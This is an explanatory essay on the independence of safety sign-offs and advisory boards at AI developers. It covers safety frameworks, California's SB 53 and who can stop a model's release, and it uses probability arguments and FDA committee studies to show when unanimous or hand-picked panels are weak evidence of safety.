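# Independence of safety sign-offs and advisory boards at AI developers

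## What is a safety sign-off, and what would make it independent?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, largely decide for themselves whether a new model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) is safe enough to use. A safety sign-off is the final decision in this process, when someone with authority records that staff may train the model further, use it inside the company or release it. Others have less power over the decision. Employees write and review the evidence. An advisory board may vote, but the company is free to reject its advice. A separate organisation, acting as an outside evaluator, may test the model or check the company's reasoning.

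The value of a safety sign-off depends on whether the people who gave it could have decided otherwise. "Independent" can mean that the judges have few ties to the company or that each judge's vote is a separate piece of evidence, and a group can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

### The documents

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer must do when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework should centre on an if-then rule. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The usual example is a model that can give real help to someone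 making a biological weapon. The "then" may be filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its files, and Stelling and colleagues argue that it should include a pause if the company cannot make the safeguards work.

In a system card, a developer describes a particular model's behaviour, test results and known risks. In a risk report, the developer also argues from the evidence to a conclusion about how dangerous its models are.

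California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives some of this paperwork legal weight by requiring large developers to publish a framework. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, the framework must cover the company's thresholds, its use of third parties, its internal governance and its assessment of safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The law lets the company choose its standards but then holds it to what it wrote, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. A violation can cost up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as one. Developers must also publish transparency reports, which they can include in a system card, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The public learns less about models that are used only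 inside the company. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly explains that developers send summaries of those risk assessments to a state office in confidence.

### From test results to approval

Suppose a developer's biologists ask a newly trained model to fix faulty laboratory protocols of the kind that would hold up someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The model does well enough to cross a threshold. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, staff normally then add safeguards, test whether they work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

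The biologists have no formal power to stop the model, but they do have influence, because a result they score just below the threshold triggers no extra safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, which leaves a lot to the scorer's judgment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or give "premature sign-off" to meet a launch date.

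Other employees then draft the risk assessment. They cannot stop the model either, but most people later in the process will read their account of the evidence and never look at the raw results. The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes reviewers should look for in these assessments, including selective use of supportive data, overconfidence about what attackers cannot do, and treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

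An internal review group reads the draft and may send it back for more tests. The company's rules determine whether the group can also refuse approval, but they are often unclear. Stelling and colleagues report that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that an outside reader cannot tell who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

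The draft and the group's view of it go to the chief executive or a senior person with delegated authority, whose decision is the sign-off. Ordinarily, this is the only point where one person's refusal reliably stops the model from going ahead.

The board of directors sits above the executives and can set policy and replace senior managers, so in principle it can stop anything. In practice, directors may have little chance to. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that many directors work part-time and rely on information from the management they oversee. Directors who learn of a release only afterwards are supervising the company, but they made no decision about that model.

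Outside evaluators may come in at almost any stage, to test the model before release, check the safeguards or read the draft assessment. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. An evaluator's bad result would delay the imaginary model's release only if someone inside the company acted on it.

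The same sequence can run more than once for one model, since further training and internal use carry their own risks. Many choices that shape the outcome never reach a sign-off. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including earlier ones about which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

### Decisions, recommendations, reviews and statements

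Companies and journalists tend to use "approved", "endorsed" and "reviewed" loosely. Four different things can lie behind those words.

| Kind of statement | What it might be for the imaginary model | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | The chief executive records that staff may release the model | Staff release it |
| Recommendation | An advisory board votes five to two for a month's delay | The chief executive accepts or rejects the advice |
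| Published review | An outside evaluator posts a report on the model's biological skills | Readers learn something; the release goes ahead unless the company changes its mind |
| Public statement | Several hundred researchers sign a letter asking the company to slow down | The company may feel pressure, but has no duty to respond |

Advisory boards vary in how binding their decisions are. An external board can issue binding decisions if the company agrees to them in a contract, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is contractual liability. In 2023 they knew of only one such body, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not the safety of AI models. Recommendations can still put pressure on a company, because board members can publish their advice or threaten to resign, and employees can threaten to leave.

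A published review has different limits. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should hold only for the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined. A favourable report on a model in March therefore does not clear its June update. Public statements are even further from a sign-off, because people who sign a letter may know the field well without having seen any test results for the model in question.

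### Five questions about institutional independence

A safety reviewer or advisory board is institutionally independent if the company does not control who is appointed, what they are paid, what information they can see or what they can publish. Checking each of these, and then whether they can stop the company from proceeding, is more informative than the word "independent" in a company's announcement.

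The company usually chooses a board's first members. Schuett and colleagues suggest giving that task to a separate formation committee and letting the board fill later vacancies itself, because otherwise the company can steer the board over time through its choice of members. Removal matters as much as appointment, and Schuett and colleagues would bar a company from dismissing members for the substance of their decisions.

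At a minimum, an auditor's fee should not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues do not think this is enough, since an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on a favourable finding. They report that rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. Few companies build frontier models, so a specialist auditor could find it hard to stay below that threshold. Owning shares in the developer can also threaten an individual's independence, and many of the best-qualified experts own some.

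Independence depends partly on what reviewers may see. A company can withhold, overstate or delay information, or bury it in long documents, and Schuett and colleagues add that it may do so unintentionally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it must tell them.

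Many agreements give the company some form of publication review, a contractual right to check, redact or block an evaluator's report. This can be justified, because a detailed account of a model's biological skills could be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues propose limiting redaction to sensitive information, leaving editorial control with the evaluator, and having the evaluator tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

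Whether the people judging safety can stop anything is a question of power more than freedom, but the two are connected. Schuett and colleagues observe that an internal board that can't enforce its decisions depends on good relations with management or the directors for its influence, which makes it awkward to deliver bad news. If the judges do have the power to stop something, it matters when they last used it. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power that nobody has exercised or tested as only a claim.

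On present evidence, most arrangements do poorly on these questions. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks a score of zero for the role of internal audit, the department that checks a company's own procedures. They scored written commitments, so a company with good habits but a vague document would look worse than it is. Brundage and colleagues consider even strong internal audit teams too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

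### Statistical independence

The other meaning of independence concerns the votes and not the voters' contracts. Votes are statistically independent if, given the truth about the model, one person's vote tells nothing about how another will vote. Say the model is in fact dangerous. Reviewers A and B are independent in this sense if

P(B approves | model dangerous, A approves) = P(B approves | model dangerous),

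and if the same holds when the model is safe. The words "given the truth" are essential. Two competent reviewers will often agree simply because both are right, and agreement of that kind is no cause for suspicion. The trouble starts when they make the same mistakes.

Five unpaid professors, chosen by a university and free to publish whatever they like, review the imaginary model. They are about as independent as reviewers can be in appointment, pay and publication, but they all rely on one company briefing, which omits a test in which the safeguards failed. All five approve the model for the same reason, though nobody lied or pressured them. The briefing is a common cause, which means a shared briefing, incentive or pressure that moves several votes at once. When the briefing is wrong, the other four approvals are predictable from the first and add almost no evidence that the model is safe.

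The question about access covers only part of this problem. Even with access to every file, the professors may still all rely on one test with a hidden flaw.

Two reviewers who are not institutionally independent may still make largely unrelated technical errors. This could happen, for example, if both work for the developer but one tests the model's biology in a laboratory study, the other attacks its safeguards as a hacker would, and each writes down a verdict before hearing the other's. But if both hold shares that will rise on a successful launch, both may lean towards approval when the evidence is unclear. Ties to the company are thus a common source of correlated votes, but not the only one.

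The Frontier Model Forum draws a related distinction between outside reviewers who confirm the developer's work, for instance by re-running its tests with identical prompts and scoring, and those who examine the same safety claim with their own methods. Re-running a test can expose a coding error or a lucky result. But because the new testers use the same questions, it will not reveal that a quiz on pathogens measured general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. The Forum therefore gives more weight to agreement between parties who used different methods. It also says that a sufficiently separate team inside the company could provide some of that variety, which fits the example of the two employees.

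### The case for insiders and the case for outsiders

A strong internal team is hard to replace when the aim is to find out what is wrong with a model. Employees know how the model was built and where it tends to fail, which an outsider would take months to learn, and they can settle questions by asking a colleague. They can also act quickly, which matters when a company updates its models often and an outside team would first need a contract, security clearance and someone to guide it. Every extra person with access to unreleased models is also a possible source of leaks. Few people are experts in both a dangerous field and AI testing, and many of them already work for developers.

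One argument for using outsiders is that a developer wants its model to be safe but also wants to launch it, and employees who judge the risk work for the company that gains from the launch. Brundage and colleagues also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. They cite tests by British and American government institutes that found faults, which developers fixed before release. These tests are good evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss, but weaker evidence about what happens when a fault is expensive to fix.

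Outside reviewers are more independent of the developer, but they have less access and time. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers who limited what evaluators could learn about a model and left them very little time to test it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a second layer of review can even weaken the first, because internal teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to catch what they miss.

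One proposed compromise is the embedded evaluator, an outsider given access inside the company similar to that of staff. Charnock and colleagues argue that this would let evaluators examine live systems and investigate unexpected results, under tighter security than remote testing allows. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluators who work inside the companies, on terms the companies set, will come to take the developer's view of the risks for granted.

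## How much does a unanimous vote prove?

A 5–0 vote to approve a model can come from five reviewers misled by the same faulty briefing, or from five who each had good evidence of their own. Someone outside the company who knows only the score can't tell which happened. They can still estimate roughly how much the score should change their mind by comparing how likely a 5–0 vote would be if the model were safe with how likely it would be if the model were unsafe.

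### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio turns that comparison into one number:

likelihood ratio = P(vote | model safe) / P(vote | model unsafe).

A ratio of 1 means the vote is no evidence either way. A reader multiplies the ratio by the odds they would have given that the model is safe before hearing the vote. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a vote with a ratio of 9 ends at 9 to 1, a 90% probability that the model is safe. Someone who starts at 1 to 9 only reaches even odds after the same vote. The probability that a model is safe therefore depends on the starting odds as well as the vote.

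In a hypothetical panel of five, each reviewer approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. An approval is then three times as likely if the model is safe (0.9/0.3), and a refusal is seven times as likely if it is unsafe (0.7/0.1), so a refusal is stronger evidence of danger than an approval is of safety.

If the votes are statistically independent, the ratios multiply. A 5–0 vote favours safety by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1. A 4–1 vote favours it by 81/7, or about 11.6 to 1. (Any of the five could be the one who refuses, but that factor of five appears in both probabilities and cancels.) A 3–2 vote has a ratio of 27/49, about 0.55, so it is mild evidence that the model is unsafe even though most of the panel approved. For someone who began at even odds, the probability that the model is safe becomes 99.6% after a 5–0 vote, 92% after a 4–1 vote and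 36% after a 3–2 vote.

### Condorcet's theorem

A large group of fairly reliable judges can be very reliable, under conditions that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, set out in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group choosing by majority between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, that this probability is above one half, and that the votes are independent. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Similarly, the more times a coin weighted towards heads is tossed, the more likely it is that most of the tosses land heads.

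On the imaginary panel, a single reviewer correctly refuses an unsafe model 70% of the time, and a majority of five does so 84% of the time. For a safe model, the chance of a correct approval rises from 90% to 99%.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) treats the conclusion that huge groups are infallible as a reason to doubt the theorems' assumptions, mainly the assumption that votes are independent. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their votes statistically independent, because they still share evidence, concepts and methods. Even noise or heat in the room can affect everyone's judgment at once.

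One repair is to assume independence only after holding constant everything the reviewers share. Given the same briefing, their remaining errors may well be unrelated. But this makes it harder to defend the other assumption, that each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong, because reviewers who are usually right may still be mostly wrong when the briefing is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the two assumptions are hardly ever both true.

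Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prefer a weaker theorem, in which voters are competent more often than not. Larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off below certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the limit is the probability that the shared facts point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. Because the limit depends on the evidence, adding people cannot make up for bad evidence. All these theorems also assume equal ability, so they don't rule out that a group becomes less reliable when it adds people much less competent than its existing members, which can happen.

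### What a common cause does to the numbers

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a common cause, such as the faulty briefing, makes all five reviewers approve whatever the truth. Otherwise they vote independently, as before. A 5–0 vote can now come about in two ways, and the probabilities add:

P(5–0 | safe) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.2 + 0.472 = 0.672

P(5–0 | unsafe) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵ = 0.2 + 0.002 = 0.202

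The ratio falls from 243 to about 3.3. Independent reviewers would almost never approve an unsafe model unanimously, so the common cause accounts for nearly all the 5–0 votes for unsafe models.

A unanimous vote from a larger panel is even weaker evidence of safety. Twenty independent reviewers would all approve a safe model only about 12% of the time. A 20–0 vote therefore has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.122 = 0.297 if the model is safe and almost exactly 0.2 if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.5.

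The common cause can't produce a 4–1 vote, so one happens only in the other 80% of cases. That 0.8 multiplies both probabilities and cancels, so the ratio stays at 11.6.

| Vote | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Ratio with the common cause | Ratio if votes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 (panel of three) | 0.783 | 0.222 | 3.5 | 27 |
| 5–0 | 0.672 | 0.202 | 3.3 | 243 |
| 20–0 | 0.297 | 0.200 | 1.5 | about 3.5 billion |
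| 4–1 | 0.262 | 0.023 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Here, a unanimous vote by three reviewers is slightly better evidence of safety than one by five, and better than one by any larger panel. For someone who starts at even odds on safety, a 5–0 vote raises the probability that the common cause was at work from 20% to 46%, and a 20–0 vote raises it to 80%.

A common cause of approval also limits how much a unanimous vote can prove. Suppose it produces unanimous approval with probability c, whether or not the model is safe. An unsafe model then gets unanimous approval with probability at least c, and a safe model gets it with probability at most 1, so unanimous approval is at most 1/c times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If c is 20%, the limit is 5 to 1, no matter how many reviewers the company adds or how good they are.

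A 4–1 vote is not always better than a 5–0 vote. The two are equally strong when

(c + 0.5905(1 − c)) / (c + 0.00243(1 − c)) = 81/7.

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives 0.562 = 11.13c, so c is about 0.05. A unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a vote with one refusal if the chance of a common cause is below 5%, and weaker if it is above. Even a 1% chance cuts the ratio for a 5–0 vote from 243 to about 48.

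The advantage of 4–1 also depends on the common cause being strong enough to sway every reviewer. Suppose that when it operates, each reviewer approves with probability 0.95 instead of 1. One reviewer will then sometimes vote no despite the common cause, so a 4–1 vote no longer rules it out. The ratio for 4–1 drops to about 4.8 and the ratio for 5–0 rises to about 4.0. For the same reason, a company can't strengthen its case by appointing someone to vote no. That person would refuse regardless, so the refusal isn't evidence about the model.

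In all these examples, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks but still slightly favours safety. That can change if the pressure to approve is more common for unsafe models, say because they are also the most valuable ones to launch. If that pressure is present for 10% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, a 20–0 vote is about 0.7 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so it counts slightly against safety.

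### The effective number of votes

Statisticians often summarise overlap between votes with a single figure:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of votes and r is the correlation between any two of them, with the truth held fixed. At r = 0 every vote counts in full. At r = 1 the whole panel amounts to one vote. Ten votes at r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and even an endless supply of such votes would never be worth more than 2.

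The formula comes from the variance of an average, which here measures how much the share of approvals would vary if the panel could repeat its vote many times. With independent votes, this variance is inversely proportional to n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the share of approvals from ten correlated reviewers varies as much as the share from a smaller number of independent ones.

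The effective number of votes is useful for deciding whether to pay for a tenth reviewer, but it doesn't measure what a particular result proves. An average vote that varies little can still be consistently wrong. In the five-reviewer example, the correlation between two votes on an unsafe model is about 0.32, so the five votes have an effective number of 2.2. A reader who treated a 5–0 result as 2.2 independent approvals would calculate a ratio of about 11, more than three times the true figure of 3.3. The formula also gives 2.2 for a 4–1 vote, although the common cause didn't affect that vote.

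A majority can outperform its average member even when votes are correlated, if the correlations are low enough. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed this in the 1990s by replacing Condorcet's independence assumption with correlations between pairs of voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his later work belongs to a group of results in which more independence leads to better majority decisions, because one voter's error is then more likely to be offset by another's correct judgment. The entry also mentions a simpler model, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability, and says that other patterns of dependence can be too complex for pairwise correlations to describe.

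### "Too good to be true"

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. Drawing on experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

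If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks when three witnesses all identify the suspect, and it never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

How suspicious unanimity should look depends heavily on how much disagreement is normal. Honest witnesses fail to pick out a guilty suspect about half the time, so as identifications accumulate without a miss, a flawed line-up soon becomes a likelier explanation than good memory. The hypothetical safety reviewers agree more readily about a safe model than witnesses do about a guilty suspect. With a 1% chance of a common cause behind their votes, unanimity becomes stronger evidence as the panel grows, up to six members.

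Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that sat with 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom every judge found guilty, according to the Talmud. Conviction required 13 to 22 guilty votes. Using modern estimates of jurors' accuracy, and assuming that judges in a biased trial vote guilty 95% of the time, they found that the probability of guilt falls as the vote nears 23–0. They admit that their exact probability curves are unlikely to be right, partly because judges who confer do not vote independently.

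The rule may have had nothing to do with statistics. The Talmud's explanation, which Gunn and colleagues quote, is that the court had to delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. One natural reading is that a court with no sympathetic judge had nobody to look for them. On that reading, the fault lies in the deliberation, and the rule makes sense even if every judge was unbiased and right. Gunn and colleagues also describe the lack of dissent as a sign that favourable evidence remained undiscovered, which is closer to their argument. But the passage they quote does not mention bias, and their model shows only that the rule could have been statistically sensible.

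### When the rules require unanimity

Some panels might approve an AI model only if nobody objects. *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), by the political scientist Timothy Feddersen and the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argues that requiring a unanimous verdict can make wrongful convictions more likely, even though it looks like extra protection. In their model, each juror has some private evidence and votes without talking to the others. If conviction has to be unanimous, one juror's vote affects the outcome only when all the others vote guilty. A juror who realizes this may reason that so many guilty votes are probably right, and vote guilty despite private evidence of innocence.

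A reviewer on the five-person panel can be strongly tempted to approve despite her doubts. Suppose release needs all five approvals, so her refusal changes the outcome only if the other four approve. If they vote on their own evidence, their approvals favour safety 81 to 1, while her own evidence counts 7 to 1 against it. The combined evidence favours safety 11.6 to 1. If she started at even odds and would accept a release at 10 to 1, she should approve.

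But the other four can reason the same way, and then their approvals no longer show what they found. Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which no juror gains by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium under a unanimity rule, jurors with evidence of innocence sometimes vote guilty. As the jury grows, the risk of convicting an innocent defendant shrinks to zero under majority rule but not under unanimity.

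The argument is weaker for a panel that talks before it votes, since the doubtful reviewer could tell the others what she found. It also assumes that reviewers care only about the right outcome. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* describes a different problem in large committees. Members with a private reason to favour one option may vote for it whatever the evidence, because one vote rarely decides the outcome. A reviewer might approve to stay on good terms with a company, or refuse for fear of being blamed for a disaster.

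### What happened when FDA committees changed how they vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices, but can reject it. Until mid-2007, panel members voted aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they went. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member who had to start admitted having hoped not to go first on such a difficult question.

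The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, with members explaining their votes only after the count. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the agency's concern that early votes created momentum. The agency also worried that spoken comments could change how later voters understood the question. It did not adopt secret ballots, because it wanted the public to know which expert held which opinion.

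In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) studied 10,466 votes on 813 drug questions between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting and 29% under the simultaneous voting that replaced it. The later questions may have been harder, so comparing these percentages is not enough to explain the drop. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which each member has private evidence and some also learn from earlier votes. They used the order of the sequential votes to estimate how many members did so, and the simultaneous votes to see how members behave when they cannot copy.

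Newham and Midjord estimate that about half the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning votes that would have gone the other way if the member had ignored the earlier ones. Even this small share can have a large effect on unanimity, because only one dissenter has to switch to turn 10–1 into 11–0. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones. Following earlier voters can be sensible for a member, who may learn from them, but the committee loses that member's own evidence. In their simulations, simultaneous voting led to more accurate assessments, especially when each member's evidence was poor.

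*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, offers a different explanation for much of the same change. They examined 1,091 voting questions from 563 meetings on drugs and devices between 1999 and 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. After they adjusted for differences in the products, questions and committees, the estimated fall was from 44.5% to 32.1%.

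Chan and Markou also measured the range of topics in each discussion, using software that places words with similar meanings close together and calculates how far a meeting's words spread out. Discussions became broader after the reform, and members put more of their questions to one another. They attribute 52.5% of the fall in unanimity to this broader discussion. They argue that members who expect to hear others' votes before casting their own have less reason to find out beforehand what the others know. Once they accounted for the discussion, the remaining effect of the voting rule was no longer statistically significant. The estimate doesn't rule out herding, though, and it relies on an indirect measure of what members learned from each other.

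The drugs' later records give some evidence that the advice improved. Of the drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from the sequential period later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 from the simultaneous period. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the agency's most serious safety label, 14 of 43 from the sequential period later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the simultaneous period. Committees recommended approval about as often as before, so they had not simply become stricter.

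Newer drugs have had less time for problems to emerge. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the difference in boxed warnings remained statistically significant but the difference in withdrawals did not. Every committee changed its rule at the same time, so there was no control group. Around then, according to Urfalino and Costa, the FDA also made it harder for experts with financial conflicts to serve. Chan and Markou adjusted for conflicts and for who sat on each committee, and their main results held when they compared only the three years on either side of the change. The fall in unanimity is therefore well supported, while the improvement in decisions is plausible but less certain.

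Even when members vote simultaneously, they have read the same briefing materials from the FDA and the manufacturer and heard each other speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at votes with a dissenting minority on one panel for heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. The evidence for simultaneous votes was fairly weak (p = 0.045), but it suggests that the order of discussion can affect votes even when there is no voting order.

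### When the evidence is plain

If the evidence is clear, competent people should agree, and it would be odd to trust them less for it. For example, a panel of biologists should vote 5–0 that a small translation model cannot help anyone build a weapon. FDA committees still agreed unanimously on more than a quarter of questions when members could not see each other's votes. In Newham and Midjord's simulations without herding, votes were unanimous 28.5% of the time when members started out 80% confident of the answer, compared with 9% when they started at even odds.

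The five-reviewer example supports the reply. Suppose the evidence for a safe model is so clear that each independent reviewer approves it with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9. With the same 20% chance of a common cause, a 5–0 vote favours safety by 4.8 to 1 and a 4–1 vote by only 1.7 to 1. A safe model would now rarely draw a refusal, so a single refusal is a real warning, and a split vote is no longer better evidence of safety than a unanimous one.

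But the ceiling of 5 to 1 remains. Clear evidence would explain why a safe model gets a unanimous vote, but it doesn't show that an unsafe one wouldn't. Chan and Markou report that the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority recommendations. The difference may be reasonable if most unanimous cases were easy, but the figures alone can't show whether they were.

The most direct way to test what a unanimous vote proves is to see how the panel handles a bad case. A company could give its reviewers the file of an older model with a serious known fault, without identifying it, and count how many approve. If they all do, their approval of the new model means little. A history of real refusals is useful for the same reason, although a panel without one may have seen only safe models.

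A sound panel should split more often when tests conflict or a model is close to a capability threshold than it does on routine questions. If it is unanimous just as often in both cases, a common cause becomes more likely. So does a selection effect, since a company that picked five people who rarely object would get the same pattern without any faulty briefing.

Finally, a reader can ask what the reviewers knew and when they made up their minds. If five reviewers write down their verdicts before any discussion, they can't have copied each other, but a flawed briefing could still have misled them all. To check for that, someone has to give other reviewers the raw results or have them run a different test of the same danger. If these new reviewers also approve, a flaw in the briefing can no longer explain the agreement.

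## How does the choice of voters change the outcome?

Suppose 20 people are qualified to judge whether a developer should release a model, and 8 of them favour release. If the company draws a panel of five by lot, the panel will unanimously favour release about 0.4% of the time, because only 56 of the 15,504 possible panels consist entirely of supporters. Someone who knows the experts' views can assemble a unanimous panel every time, even if all five members are excellent, vote honestly and independently, and receive accurate briefings.

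This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by who was chosen, who volunteered or who stayed. Independent ballots can't correct it, because the distortion occurs before anyone votes.

### Four routes to a favourable panel

A company with a stake in the outcome can influence it most directly by appointing the voters itself. It doesn't need to ask candidates how they would vote, since their published work and their history with the company are often a good enough guide.

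Experts can also select themselves. Suppose the company invites all 20, and three quarters of the supporters accept but only a quarter of the opponents do, perhaps because critics refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement or be publicly associated with the company. Six supporters and three opponents then volunteer. A panel drawn by lot from these nine has a majority for release 88% of the time, compared with 30% for a panel drawn from all 20. Self-selection could equally favour refusal, if the people most worried about AI are the most eager to serve.

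A third way to change the outcome is to replace members after the panel is chosen. If the company draws five names by lot but can then swap one opponent for a supporter, the chance of a majority for release rises from 30% to 69%. The company has the same opportunity if a member resigns in protest and it picks the successor.

The last way to change the outcome is to keep the same people but change what they are asked, or which expertise counts. For example, 14 of the 20 might agree that the tests found no serious danger, even though 6 of those 14 oppose release because they think the tests were too weak. The majority of a randomly drawn panel would then answer favourably about the tests 87% of the time. A company could truthfully announce that answer and give readers the impression that most experts supported the launch.

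| How the panel of five comes about | Favourable majority | Unanimously favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by lot from all 20 | 30% | 0.4% |
| Picked by someone who knows their views | 100% | 100% |
| Drawn by lot from the nine volunteers | 88% | 5% |
| Drawn by lot, then one opponent swapped for a supporter | 69% | 6% |
| Drawn by lot, but asked only about the test results | 87% | 13% |

A committee can lack relevant expertise by accident. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, mention an FDA committee's meeting on the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

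Whoever chooses the questions for advisers can also choose not to consult them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, summarises a study of 409 committee meetings between 2010 and 2021. The FDA sometimes approved a drug after a negative vote, in most cases without reconvening the advisers first. It also sought outside advice less often over time. The review interprets this as a strategy to avoid scrutiny of controversial reversals. New data may have settled some of the advisers' doubts, but outsiders can't tell from only the votes that took place.

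### Why a chosen panel's refusal is stronger evidence than its approval

A company that can't predict experts' views of a particular model can still appoint people who are easy to satisfy. Their approvals are much weaker evidence of safety than those of demanding reviewers, though their refusals are almost as strong evidence of danger. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 95% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones. An approval is then only 1.36 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.95/0.70), while a refusal is 6 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one (0.30/0.05). For the more demanding reviewers in the earlier five-person example, these ratios were 3 and 7.

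If five lenient reviewers vote independently and all approve, their vote favours safety by 4.6 to 1, compared with 243 to 1 for five of the more demanding reviewers. If four of the lenient reviewers approve and one rejects, the vote is evidence of danger, by about 1.8 to 1.

With strict reviewers, by contrast, an approval is stronger evidence than a refusal. If a reviewer approves 30% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, an approval is six times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, while a refusal is only 1.36 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. A single approval from this reviewer is better evidence of safety than unanimous approval from the lenient panel.

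Competent reviewers don't solve the problem if the company already knows what they think of the model. Suppose all 20 experts are as good as the demanding reviewers, form their opinions independently, and share them informally with the company, which then appoints five who approve. The company will almost certainly find five if the model is safe, but it will also find five 76% of the time if the model is unsafe, because each of the 20 has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it. A unanimous vote is therefore only 1.3 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A company that could not find five approvals among the 20 would have nearly conclusive evidence of danger, but it would have little reason to convene the panel and reveal that evidence to others.

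### Financial ties and votes at the FDA

The FDA's advisory committees are useful for studying the choice of voters because their public transcripts record individual members' votes and the financial interests they disclosed. Lurie and colleagues analysed 221 meetings of drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a financial tie to a company that the discussion might affect. The FDA excluded members over such ties only about 1% of the time.

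Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, and 34 of those votes were unanimous, so they couldn't show whether members with ties voted differently from their colleagues. In the 23 meetings left for the main comparison, members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to favour the drug as members without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). The ratio was 1.20 for ties to a competitor of the drug's maker and 0.74 for ties to the maker itself. The 0.74 figure came from 11 meetings, and its interval of 0.39 to 1.39 is compatible with a sizeable bias in either direction.

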